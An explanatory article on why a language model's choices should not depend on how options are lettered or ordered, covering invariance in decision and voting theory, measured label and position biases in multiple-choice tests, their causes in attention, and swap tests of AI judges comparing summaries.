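# When an AI's choices should not depend on how the options are labeled or ordered

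## What it means to relabel options

Many uses of artificial intelligence involve choosing from a list. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, might answer a multiple-choice question, judge which of two summaries is better, or pick a software tool for a task. Whoever writes the list decides the order of the options and which letter, number or name goes with each. These decisions can change what the model picks. Often that is an error, because the letter "A" carries no information about the option beside it. In other cases the labels or the order do carry information, or they help several agents coordinate their choices, and the model should use them.

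Suppose a travel assistant has to book one of three journeys, and suppose it could receive the list in either of two forms.

| Place in the list | Menu 1 | Menu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A. Train, 4 hours, 60 euros | C. Coach, 7 hours, 25 euros |
| 2 | B. Coach, 7 hours, 25 euros | A. Flight, 1 hour, 140 euros |
| 3 | C. Flight, 1 hour, 140 euros | B. Train, 4 hours, 60 euros |

The *content* of an option is what it is or does, apart from its label and position. One option's content here is a four-hour train trip for 60 euros. The *label* is the letter, number or name that identifies the option, and the *position* is its place in the displayed list. *Relabeling* means changing labels or positions while keeping every option's content the same. Menu 2 is a relabeling of Menu 1. The train option has moved from A to B and from the top of the list to the bottom, but the trip still takes four hours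 and costs 60 euros.

An assistant that wants the train answers "A" to Menu 1 and "B" to Menu 2. An assistant that always answers "A" books the train from Menu 1 and the flight from Menu 2. It has a *label bias*, a tendency to favor an identifier regardless of where it appears or which option it stands for. An assistant that always takes the top line books the train and then the coach. It has a *position bias*, a tendency to favor a place in the list regardless of what is listed there. All three give the same answer to Menu 1, so nobody could tell them apart by that answer alone.

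Menu 2 separates the two biases only because its letters are out of alphabetical order. Many experiments keep the letters in order and move only the contents. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) used this design. It placed the correct answer at A, B, C and D in turn and found that some models avoided D. As the paper acknowledges, this design cannot show whether those models avoid the letter D or the last place, because D was always last.

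An *invariant choice* picks the same content, with the same probability, after any relabeling. As a formula:

P(σ(i) | σ(menu)) = P(i | menu) for every option i and every permutation σ.

Here i is the identifier of an option in the original menu, and P(i | menu) is the probability that the system answers with i. The permutation σ (sigma) reassigns the identifiers among the options, σ(menu) is the resulting menu, and σ(i) is the new identifier of the option that was originally i. Between Menu 1 and Menu 2, σ sends A to B, B to C and C to A. If the assistant answers A, B and C to Menu 1 with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it must answer B, C and A to Menu 2 with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The equation also covers reordering if i is a position in the list instead of a letter.

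This is a standard property of models of choice in economics. *Amortized Inference for Correlated Discrete Choice Models via Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) states it as "Relabeling alternatives permutes choice probabilities" and builds it into the structure of a neural network so that the network always satisfies it. The requirement is modest because it rules out only one source of error. An assistant that always books the most expensive journey is invariant, and so is one that picks among the three journeys with equal probability.

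### How a menu reaches a language model

A human traveler can ignore the letters. A language model receives the whole menu as one sequence of *tokens*, which are short pieces of text such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and the label "A" is a token just as "Train" is. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes a model's state at each step as the prompt plus the tokens the model has produced so far. Even a small change to the sequence gives a different state, probably one that did not occur in training. Menu 1 and Menu 2 are therefore different inputs, and the model has to learn that the difference does not matter.

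Language models receive information about position separately from the words themselves. Most current models are transformers, networks that combine information from different tokens through an operation called attention. Attention by itself ignores order. *Graphical einops* (2026) rederives the familiar result that shuffling the stored tokens attention draws on leaves its output unchanged. Designers therefore have to supply the order, usually by adding information about each token's position. A model needs this information to distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", which contain the same words. But the same information also lets it treat the first option in a list differently from the last.

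Labels have associations. "A" is a common English word and a good grade, and *ABCD* (2026), which compared several sets of option symbols, concluded that the symbols' earlier meanings may affect the task and make results less stable. Researchers disagree about whether a model's bias toward certain options depends more on label or position. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, agrees with earlier work that traces the bias mainly to the label token. On a set of legal questions, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found the bias "positional first and token-dependent second". The answer may well differ by model and task, which is a good reason to distinguish "label" from "position".

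### Two identical options

Suppose a menu has two lines, "A. A 20-euro voucher" and "B. A 20-euro voucher", and σ swaps their contents. The swap leaves the page unchanged, so σ(menu) and menu are the same input, and the formula gives P(B | menu) = P(A | menu). If the system has to answer A or B, the two probabilities add up to 1, so each must be 1/2.

A deterministic rule always gives the same answer to the same input, so it assigns every answer a probability of 0 or 1, never the 1/2 that invariance requires when two options tie. A rule therefore cannot be both deterministic and invariant if it must make a *forced choice* between tied options, meaning that the question allows no reply such as "equal" or "cannot say". The system can toss a coin and lose determinism, answer "equal" where the question permits it, or always choose A in a tie and lose invariance. Always choosing A does no harm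 with the two vouchers, because the customer gets 20 euros either way. It does harm if the system also starts choosing A by habit when the options differ, or if someone counts the answers and mistakes the A's for a preference.

*An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) proves a general version of this result for rules that turn standings with ties into a complete ranking. Feys calls a rule anonymous if relabeling the players in the input relabels the output in the same way. Suppose some permutation σ leaves all the available information unchanged but maps player x to a different player. An anonymous rule must then return a ranking that σ also leaves unchanged, but no such ranking exists. If x ranks above σ(x), then σ(x) must rank above σ(σ(x)), and so on, until the chain returns to x and puts x above itself. The same argument rules out x ranking below σ(x).

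This theorem also applies to options that are not duplicates. In one of Feys's examples, football team A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, all by the same margin, and the three had identical results against everyone else. The teams are different, but the match record gives no reason to rank any one of them first. Feys adds another solution, which is to bring in new information. After the 2010 match between John Isner and Nicolas Mahut ended 70–68 in the final set, Wimbledon introduced a short playoff at 12–12 to produce a winner when the record up to that point could not. A travel assistant can likewise get new information by asking the customer another question.

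A deterministic rule can choose between equally good options without depending on their labels or order. Suppose a red and a blue umbrella have the same price, and the customer does not care about color. The rule "buy the red one" is deterministic, and it is also invariant because it picks the red umbrella whatever its letter or position. The argument for a coin toss applies only when the options do not differ in anything the rule may use.

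### Description invariance and neutrality

The idea that choices should be invariant has roots in decision theory and voting theory. In decision theory, Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, state a principle of invariance, which requires that different representations of the same choice problem lead to the same preference. They consider invariance and dominance (choose an option that is better in some circumstances and worse in none) the most compelling principles behind expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. They note that invariance is so basic that theorists usually assume it without stating it.

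People's choices can change when the same options are described differently. Tversky and Kahneman report an experiment in which respondents chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. One group read that 90 of 100 surgery patients live through the period after the operation, and the other read that 10 of 100 die during it. The remaining figures given to the two groups were also equivalent. Among respondents given the survival figures, 18 percent chose radiation, compared with 44 percent of those given the mortality figures. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

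Language models also show such effects. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) let models decide which of seven information cards to read before choosing between a safe and a risky option. In most of the six models, access to the cards narrowed the gap between choices under the gain wording and the loss wording, but seldom to within the 10-point limit the researchers had set beforehand. In two models, the gap was larger when they could read more cards.

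Relabeling is a narrower test than these. Rewording a treatment leaves some room to argue about whether the two texts mean the same thing. A relabeled menu repeats every description word for word, so it is harder to justify a change in the model's choice between Menu 1 and Menu 2.

Voting theorists call their version of the principle neutrality. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, studied a group of n people who decide between two alternatives. Write each vote D as 1 for one alternative, −1 for the other and 0 for indifference, and write the group's decision f in the same way, with 0 for a tie. Neutrality then requires

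f(−D₁, …, −Dₙ) = −f(D₁, …, Dₙ).

Under a neutral rule, if every voter switches sides, the decision must switch too. May proved that majority rule is the only rule that is neutral, treats all voters alike, always returns a single result and responds positively when a voter changes sides. Hansen (2009) explains in *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision* why equal numbers of votes must give a tie. If the rule picked a winner, reversing every vote would have to reverse the winner. But each side would still have the same number of votes, and a rule that treats voters alike can depend only on those numbers, so the winner would also have to stay the same. May's framework avoids this contradiction by allowing a tie (the result 0). In the terms used above, it gives up forced choice.

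In *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*, Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019) extend neutrality to any number of alternatives and any permutation of them. They explain it as the condition that the choice must not depend on the alternatives' names. A neutral rule may depend only on the votes, so in a vote between the two umbrellas, "red" counts as a name and "buy the red one" now fails. Whether a feature is a label or content therefore depends on what information the chooser may properly use.

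Neutrality is also not always right. In *Social Choice Theory*, the philosopher Christian List gives the example of a jury that needs a supermajority to convict. That rule treats "guilty" and "innocent" unequally, but a presumption of innocence may justify the difference.

### When a relabeling is arbitrary

It is fair to expect an AI to choose the same option after relabeling only if the relabeling is arbitrary, meaning that it changes nothing that should affect the choice. The relabeling must not change the truth of any option, the payoffs, the relevant evidence, or what other agents expect.

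Relabeling can change whether an option is true. The simplest case is an exam question whose last option reads "Both A and B". Moving the other answers to new letters changes what this option means and may make it false, so a careful relabeling also updates the cross-reference. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) makes the same point about training data, where consistently renaming symbols preserves a task that depends only on the pattern among them, but a renaming that breaks fixed relations between symbols produces a different task.

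A code that looks like a label can also affect payoffs. Suppose an agent hires contractors by typing a code into a booking system, and code 17 belongs to a plumber. The code determines who turns up and what the job costs. If someone prints 17 beside the electrician's description without changing the system's records, an agent that follows the description will hire the wrong person.

The order of options can be evidence about which one is correct. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) had language models write multiple-choice questions and recorded where they put the correct answer. Gemini models favored B and C, LLaMA models favored A in several settings, and nearly all models underused D. Someone guessing on a quiz they know a Gemini model wrote therefore has a reason to prefer B to D, and shuffling the answers would remove that reason. Whether this evidence is relevant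 depends on the purpose of the choice. It is relevant to a contestant who only wants to be right, but an examiner testing the contestant's knowledge of history will regard it as a leak and shuffle the answers.

When agents need to make the same choice, what they expect of each other matters. Two hikers who have lost touch may both head for hut 1 of three identical huts, because it stands out and each expects the other to think so (a *focal point*). If their maps number the huts differently, they end up in different places. Such expectations also complicate some findings about wording. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models two versions of a voting task with the same incentives. The models chose option B in 4.3 percent of trials under an instrumental wording and in 68.8 percent under a cooperative one. Wang and Zhang treat the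 gap as a vulnerability to wording, and much of it may be. But the task was a threshold vote, where the result depends on how many others choose the same option. A model that reads the cooperative wording could reasonably expect more cooperation from other models reading the same text.

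## Multiple-choice questions under new letters and a new order

The case for invariance is clearest when a factual question has one right answer. If today's meeting has moved to tomorrow, October 16, 1924, then today is October 15, whatever letter that date is given and wherever it appears in the list. A model that answers October 15 under one arrangement and a different date under another has made at least one mistake.

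Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, tested 41 language model versions on this question and 59 others. The full study covers 59 versions, sometimes several from one model family. The questions come from BIG-Bench Hard, a public collection of reasoning problems, with ten from each of six categories, including date calculation, logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects. Fifty have an objectively right answer. The other ten ask how to read an ambiguous sentence, so the researchers could only check whether a model agreed with the benchmark's answer key.

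### Why the same prompt goes out twice

Each version answered each question in four forms. For the date question, which has five options, they looked like this:

| Form | What changed | Where October 15, 1924 stood |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Nothing; letters run from A to E | A, first line |
| Relabeled | Same lines, now lettered B, C, D, E, A | B, first line |
| Reordered | The E line moved to the top, each letter staying with its date | A, second line |
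| Exact repeat | Nothing; the base prompt again, character for character | A, first line |

This design changes labels and positions separately, which is impossible when the letters always stay in alphabetical order. Before comparing answers, the researchers replaced each letter with the content it stood for, so an "A" in the base form and a "B" in the relabeled form counted as the same answer if they stood for the same content.

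The exact repeat measures how often a model's answers change when the prompt stays the same. Developers can reduce this variation by setting the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to zero, but some variation often remains. Suppose 8 answers in 100 change after relabeling. If 6 in 100 also change when the model gets the original prompt again, the new letters explain only about 2 of the 8.

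For one question, let B, V and R be the contents that a version chose in the base form, the variant (relabeled or reordered) and the repeat. Satla and Nagaraj compute

excess = 1[V ≠ B] − 1[R ≠ B],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A question scores 1 if the answer changed only in the variant, −1 if it changed only in the repeat, and 0 if it changed in both or neither. The researchers average these scores over questions, then over versions, and then over groups of related releases, so that a family with many releases does not dominate. The result counts changes of any kind, including changes for the better. It also cannot show which particular changes the new letters caused, since a single repeat gives only a rough idea of how unstable each answer is.

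The table gives the excess in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals.

| Group of versions | After relabeling | After reordering |
|---|---|---|
| 18 versions, temperature 0 requested (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and others) | 6.71 (4.63 to 8.83) | 8.15 (5.74 to 10.73) |
| 10 versions, temperature 0 requested (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4) | 11.80 (7.16 to 17.17) | 16.57 (11.83 to 21.36) |
| 13 versions, no temperature sent (o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6) | 0.70 (0.00 to 1.54) | 0.56 (−0.13 to 1.17) |

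Satla and Nagaraj warn against comparing the groups, because they contain different models as well as different settings. The results therefore don't establish that omitting the temperature setting fixes the problem, or that GPT-5.4 is a step back from GPT-4o. The third group, for example, includes o3 and GPT-5, which work through a problem at length before answering, and that could explain its low figures just as well. Comparisons within each group are much safer, because the same version answers the same question in every form. But they cover only one rotation of the letters and one of the lines, and other arrangements might change more or fewer answers.

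On the 50 objective questions, reordering changed 113 of 500 answers in the group of ten, while exact repetition changed 26. Of the 113 changes, 33 went from right to wrong, 48 from wrong to right, and 32 from one wrong answer to another, so the new order happened to raise the score slightly. In the group of thirteen, reordering changed two of 645 answers and repetition changed one.

### What an unchanged score can hide

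GPT-4o answered 39 of the 50 objective questions correctly in the base form and 39 after relabeling, but 11 of its answers changed. The score stayed the same because five right answers became wrong and five wrong answers became right. The other change was from one wrong answer to another. When the questions were repeated exactly, four answers changed.

Accuracy misses this because it records only the difference between gains and losses:

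change in accuracy = (answers gained − answers lost) / questions = (5 − 5) / 50 = 0.

In total, 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 answers changed. Subtracting the four that changed on exact repetition leaves GPT-4o with an excess of seven answers in 50, or 14 percentage points. It answered 31 questions correctly in all three forms (base, relabeled and reordered), so eight of the 39 it originally got right were wrong in at least one of the two new arrangements. Satla and Nagaraj picked this example after seeing the data, and it shows that such changes can happen but not how often they do.

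The hidden changes matter little to someone who wants to know GPT-4o's average on such questions, since the average was the same, but someone who relies on the answer to one particular question could get the wrong date because of how the options are lettered.

A test of a Korean language model's social biases had a similar result. One of the three options was "unknown", and the test counted how often the model chose it. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested each question with the options in all three rotations and found that a single fixed rotation misstated the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points. Yet on 7.8 percent of the questions, the model switched between "unknown" and a substantive answer when only the position of the options changed.

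Equal gains and losses do not show that the changes were random either. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the American law school admission test, shuffling the options changed 0.5 to 6.2 percent of frontier models' answers and 25 to 30 percent of small models' answers. Gains and losses were about equal, which the study attributes to chance variation instead of position bias. That may be right, but GPT-4o's gains and losses after relabeling were also equal, and it still changed nearly three times as many answers as when the same test was repeated exactly. Repeating the unchanged test is better evidence of whether changes are random than comparing gains with losses.

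Counting how often a model picks each letter has a blind spot of its own. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, asked every question once per rotation, so that each option content appeared once under each letter. If a model sticks to one content throughout, its answers to that question fall once on A, once on B and so on. Only questions whose answer changes can make the letter counts uneven. It follows that

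spread of all answers over letters = flip rate × spread of the changing questions' answers over letters.

The *flip rate* is the share of questions whose chosen content changes across the rotations, and "spread" is the standard deviation of the letters' shares. For example, one model might flip on 20 percent of questions and, on those questions, choose A 40 percent of the time and each other letter 20 percent. A second model might flip on 40 percent of questions but lean toward A half as strongly, choosing A 32.5 percent of the time on those questions and each other letter 22.5 percent. Over all questions, both models choose A 28 percent of the time and B, C and D 24 percent each. They therefore appear equally biased by spread or any other score that uses only the letter counts, although the second model changes its answers on twice as many questions.

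### Picks where no option is better

Satla and Nagaraj also gave models choices with no right answer. In one task, a model had to pick one of four labels, ZK, MP, RV or QT, which the prompt described as arbitrary identifiers without meaning. The researchers sent each model 50 requests with the labels in changing orders. One version of Cohere's Command model showed a label bias, choosing RV in 47 of its 48 usable replies even though RV's position in the list changed. Grok 3 showed a position bias, choosing the first label all 50 times, whichever label it was.

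*Total variation distance* measures how far such picks are from an even split. For four options with observed shares p₁ to p₄, it is

TV = ½ (|p₁ − ¼| + |p₂ − ¼| + |p₃ − ¼| + |p₄ − ¼|).

The Cohere model chose ZK 0 times, MP once, RV 47 times and QT 0 times, which gives shares of 0, 0.021, 0.979 and 0. The distance from an even split is ½ (0.25 + 0.229 + 0.729 + 0.25) = 0.729. This is the fraction of replies, here 35 of 48, that would have to move to another label to make the split even. With four options, the distance can range from 0 to 0.75.

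The same formula works for positions, and computing it both ways separates the two habits:

| Model | Distance by label | Distance by position |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere Command | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Grok 3 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

Grok 3's small distance by label reflects only which labels happened to come first.

Habits like these are common. Satla and Nagaraj found uneven picks in 743 of 1,053 combinations of version, task and label set, with an average distance of 0.33. In a test of how often models picked the first option, they favored it in 266 combinations and avoided it in 211.

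Picking one label more often than the others is not in itself an error. The prompt permits all four labels and doesn't require a random choice, so RV is an acceptable reply however often the model gives it. An even split is only a baseline for measuring how concentrated the picks are. Always choosing RV, like always taking voucher A, breaks invariance, but it harms nobody unless the same habit also decides questions that have a right answer.

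It is unclear how closely unevenness in arbitrary picks is related to answer changes on real questions. Satla and Nagaraj could compare this unevenness with the excess answer changes on the 60 questions for 17 versions. The association was 0.04 for relabeling and 0.17 for reordering, and both intervals included zero. Seventeen versions are too few to rule out a link, but the result means that a test with arbitrary labels cannot replace a test with real questions.

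### A preference for certain letters

A habit of choosing a particular letter when the options seem equally good could also change the answer when one option seems only slightly better. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proposes a simple account of how. It assumes that the probability of answering with a letter is proportional to the product of the model's prior preference for that letter and its belief in the content beside it.

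Suppose a model has a prior preference of 0.30 for A and 0.20 for D, and a belief of 0.45 in the right answer and 0.40 in its closest rival. If the right answer is at A and the rival is at D, multiplying preference by belief gives 0.135 for the right answer and 0.08 for the rival, so the model answers correctly. If the two swap places, the right answer gets 0.09 and the rival gets 0.12, so the model answers wrongly. On an easier question, with beliefs of 0.90 and 0.04, the model answers correctly in both orders, because the letter preference can change the answer only when the two beliefs are close.

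Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models from 2023 and found that moving the right answers had large effects. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. Its score rose to 68.2 percent when the researchers moved every right answer to A, and fell to 41.2 percent when they moved them all to D.

Moving the answers changes letter and position together, so the researchers ran two further tests to separate them. They measured how much accuracy varied with the letter of the right answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation across letters was 5.5 points. When they shuffled the letters, so that B could appear at any position in the list, it was still 5.1. If the model had been favoring a position, shuffling should have evened out accuracy across the letters. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, the standard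 deviation fell to 1.0. The researchers concluded that the letter tokens were a main cause of the bias, although the accuracy of LLaMA-30B and some other models remained clearly uneven without letters.

The cause of the preference for particular letters is less certain. Zheng and colleagues suspect an interaction between the training data, its order, the size of the model and the training settings. Models of different sizes from the same family, trained on the same data, did not share a consistent favorite, which suggests that the preference doesn't come from some letters being correct more often in the training text alone.

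Newer evidence supports part of this account. Across 41 open-weight models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found that answers flipped mostly where a model's two leading options had similar probabilities. Given one question that flipped and one that did not, the one that flipped had the smaller gap between those probabilities about 85 percent of the time. The changed answers also tended toward the letters favored by each model's estimated prior. Dividing the estimated prior out of the probabilities weakened this tendency but barely changed the number of questions that flipped. The prior therefore seems to explain which letter an answer changes to better than it explains why the answer changes. The correction may have had little effect on the number of flips because it uses an average over many questions, while a model's preference for a letter may vary from question to question.

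These measurements take the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that when a model's written answer differs from that letter, the written answer changes less when the options are reordered. The figures for open-weight models may therefore overstate the inconsistency that users see.

### How order enters the computation

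Grok 3 kept picking the option listed first through every change of label, so a prior preference for the token "A" cannot explain its picks. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the dependence on order to two features of attention. The other parts of a transformer process a token the same way wherever it appears.

The first feature is the *causal mask*, which lets each token draw information only from itself and earlier tokens. In a travel menu, the words "4 hours, 60 euros" can draw on the descriptions of the coach and the flight if the train is listed last, but not if it is listed first. The model therefore builds a different internal representation of the train in each case, even though the train's description is the same.

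The second is *position encoding*. A common form, rotary encoding, rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle proportional to each token's position. How strongly two tokens match then depends partly on the distance between them, which generally favors nearby tokens. In an experiment with 20 documents, only one of which held the answer, Wang and colleagues found that the causal mask generally favored distant content, while rotary encoding generally favored nearby content. They then built a version of attention that lets information flow between documents in both directions and assigns them positions by importance, and proved that its output does not depend on their order.

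It may seem odd that the causal mask helps early tokens, since all it does is hide later ones. The reason is that early tokens also reach the end of the text through the tokens in between. Take three tokens, and let each divide its attention equally among the tokens it can see. After one layer, the third token has drawn a third of its information from each. In the next layer it again averages all three, but half of what the second token now carries came from the first. The third token's information therefore comes

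- from the first token: 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/9 = 61 percent
- from the second token: 1/6 + 1/9 = 28 percent
- from the third token itself: 1/9 = 11 percent.

After another layer, the first token's share is 79 percent. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that in networks made only of causal attention without position encoding, the first token's share approaches 100 percent as the number of layers grows, under mild conditions on the weights.

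Position encoding pulls the other way. Wu and colleagues analyze a simple kind that reduces attention by a fixed amount m for every token of distance. After t layers, the token with the most influence lies about

x* = t / (eᵐ − 1)

tokens back. With m = 0.5, that is about 15 tokens after ten layers and 31 after twenty. Adding layers moves the peak toward the beginning of the text, and a stronger penalty moves it toward the end. Rotary encoding leads to the same trade-off, with a weaker pull toward recent tokens.

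This theory cannot predict which option a given model will favor, because the first token of a prompt usually belongs to the instructions and real models have components that the theorem leaves out. Training also matters. In experiments with small networks, Wu and colleagues found that networks trained on sequences where the relevant item was always first or last did worse on items in the middle. Networks trained without that pattern did not have this weakness. The 211 cases in which models avoided the first option also suggest that a pull toward early tokens is only part of the explanation.

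### Results on recent models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the right answers to MMLU questions at A, B, C and D in turn and measured the gap between each model's best and worst scores. The small Qwen3-1.7B had a gap of 15.3 points when it answered directly and 56.9 points when the prompt included five solved examples. DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had a gap of 8.1 points without examples and 1.5 points when the prompt asked it to think step by step. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points with or without step-by-step prompting. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored almost equally well at every position in its thinking mode, where it reasons at length before answering. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting did little to reduce this kind of bias in GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the benefit of reasoning may depend on how well a model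 reasons.

English results do not hold in every language. On Chinese versions of the questions, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even with step-by-step prompting. Qwen3-32B's gap was 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic. Li and colleagues kept the letters in alphabetical order, so the gaps they measured combine label and position bias.

Ok and colleagues tested three commercial models, two of them from the GPT-6 generation, on MMLU questions, asking for a one-letter reply. They compared reordering the answer options with repeating the question unchanged.

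| Model | Answers changed on exact repeat | Answers changed after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answers clearly more often when the options were reordered than when the same ordering was repeated. Across four orderings, 34.2 percent of its answers changed at least once, but two replies to the same ordering also differed on 16.8 percent of the questions. The measurements do not show how much of the 34.2 percent is due to order. A test for uneven use of the letters found no sign of it in any of the three models.

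Good results like GPT-6.1 Sol's are partly due to easy questions. If a model's answer to a question changes with the ordering, it must be wrong in at least one ordering, so high accuracy limits how many answers can change. If a model averages 98 percent over four orderings of a set of questions, its answers can change on at most 4 × 2 = 8 percent of them, however biased it is. *Bits or permutations?* cites a July 2026 study by Tamba, which tested four commercial models and could detect position bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60 and 95 percent. A model that looks invariant on MMLU may still depend on letters and order when questions are hard enough to leave it undecided between two options.

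## An AI judge comparing two summaries

Suppose an editor wants to know which of two language models writes better summaries of science news. Reading hundreds of pairs takes weeks, so the editor asks an *LLM judge*, a language model that compares or grades outputs, to pick the better summary in each pair, then counts the wins. Developers rank models this way, and some also use the verdicts to train models. Like many comparisons, this one has no answer key, so the editor cannot mark each verdict right or wrong. The editor can still check whether the verdict is invariant, meaning that it stays the same when the two summaries swap places, because their order does not affect which one is better.

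Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, ran this check on 200 articles that the Guardian's science section published between July and October 2025. Four models (GPT-OSS-120b, Kimi-K2, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-235B) summarized every article, giving six pairs of summaries per article and 1,200 in all. Four judges (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1) compared every pair in both orders, with the article above the summaries in one layout and below them in the other. All four judges date from 2024 or 2025, so the results come from models that are no longer the strongest.

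### Making the summaries equally long

When the judges compared the first drafts, the longer summary won about 74 percent of the time. Swapping the order of the summaries cannot reveal this preference, because a judge that always picks the longer summary picks the same one in both orders. Length is part of a summary's content, and whether it should count depends on what makes a summary good.

The models often missed the length they were asked for. The target was a tenth of the article's length, and the share of first drafts within 10 percent of that target ranged from 60 percent for GPT-OSS-120b to 7 percent for GLM-4.5-Air. The researchers therefore had a program count the words in each draft. If a draft fell outside the target range, the model received the draft's word count, the target and the difference, and wrote a new version. The feedback did not suggest which facts to keep or cut.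 Only four of the 800 summaries were still outside the range after 100 drafts.

With these summaries, the longer one won about 57 percent of the time, and the average length gap between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one. Repeated rewriting could have changed a summary's quality as well as its length, but the number of rewrites had almost no correlation with the judges' preferences or their sensitivity to order. Matching the lengths also removed a difference the judges had relied on, which made the comparisons closer, so position can more easily affect the outcome.

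### The swap test

The *swap test* shows a judge the same pair of summaries in both orders and compares the two verdicts. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, trace the test to MT-Bench (2023), which introduced LLM judges and a set of chat questions to try them on. Under forced choice, a judge picks either the same summary twice or the same position twice. In the second case, the preferred summary changed, which Zarei and colleagues call a *strict reversal*. The table gives rounded percentages of the 1,200 pairs.

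| Judge | Place of the article | First position twice | Second position twice | Strict reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Above | 52.2 | 1.0 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Below | 7.2 | 25.5 | 32.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Above | 10.7 | 17.3 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Below | 10.2 | 35.8 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | Above | 15.4 | 11.7 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | Below | 8.4 | 40.2 | 48.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Above | 19.3 | 5.9 | 25.2 |
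| GPT-OSS-120b | Below | 11.3 | 12.3 | 23.7 |

The judges usually favored the summary next to the article, which was the first when the article came above the summaries and the second when it came below. This held in seven of the eight settings, although GPT-OSS-120b barely leaned either way with the article below. DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favored the first summary in one layout and the second in the other. A finding that a judge prefers the first answer therefore applies only to the prompt used to test it.

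A bias toward text somewhere between the beginning and end of the prompt would fit the pattern and is consistent with Wu and colleagues' analysis of attention, but the experiment did not test the cause. A simple bias toward early or recent text would not fit, because it would favor the same position in both layouts. Moving the article above the summaries is not a general remedy, since it reduced reversals for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini but increased them for DeepSeek-V3.1.

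Some reversals are not caused by the order of the summaries. The researchers reran identical prompts for 50 of the articles, with the article below the summaries. Under forced choice, 1.6 percent of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 4.1 percent of DeepSeek-V3.1's changed between runs, compared with 12.8 percent for GPT-5-mini and 14.9 percent for GPT-OSS-120b. Subtracting these rates from the reversal rates on the same articles, as in the multiple-choice tests with exact repeats, leaves roughly 44 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, 32 for GPT-5-mini, 28 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 8 for GPT-OSS-120b. Most of GPT-OSS-120b's reversals in this layout could therefore be run-to-run variation.

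### Counting "equal" verdicts

If the judge may also answer "equal", a pair can end in four ways. Take an invented set of 100 pairs:

| Result over the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The same summary wins twice | 50 |
| The same position wins twice | 30 |
| One summary wins in one order, "equal" in the other | 10 |
| "Equal" in both orders | 10 |

Zarei and colleagues compute four main rates from these counts:

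- strict reversal = 30 / 100 = 30 percent
- total order disagreement = (30 + 10) / 100 = 40 percent
- stable abstention = 10 / 100 = 10 percent
- winner coverage = 50 / 100 = 50 percent.

*Total order disagreement* covers every pair whose result depends on the order, including those where a winner in one order becomes "equal" in the other. *Stable abstention* means the judge answers "equal" in both orders, so the order doesn't change its answer. *Winner coverage* is the share of pairs for which the judge names the same winner in both orders.

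A low disagreement rate means little without the coverage, because a judge that answers "equal" to everything has zero disagreement and zero coverage. It also helps to know how often the judge reverses its choice when it names a winner in both orders, which here is 30 / (30 + 50) = 37.5 percent. The share of "equal" replies is less informative, because different patterns of replies can produce the same share. In the example it is (10 + 2 × 10) / 200 = 15 percent, but it would also be 15 percent if 15 pairs got "equal" twice or if 30 pairs got "equal" once. The 30 pairs would all count as disagreements, while the 15 would not.

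### Does position decide when quality does not?

Zarei and colleagues interpret position bias as a fallback that a judge uses when it has to pick a winner but cannot detect a difference in quality. In the extreme case, the two summaries are identical, and a deterministic judge has to pick the same position in both orders, as with the two identical vouchers.

The reversed pairs were only slightly more alike than the consistent ones, whereas on this reading one would expect a clear difference. The researchers measured similarity by turning each summary into a vector of numbers and computing the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The average was 0.876 for reversed pairs and 0.868 for consistent ones. A comparison of the summaries' grammatical and logical structure gave 0.375 and 0.371, respectively.

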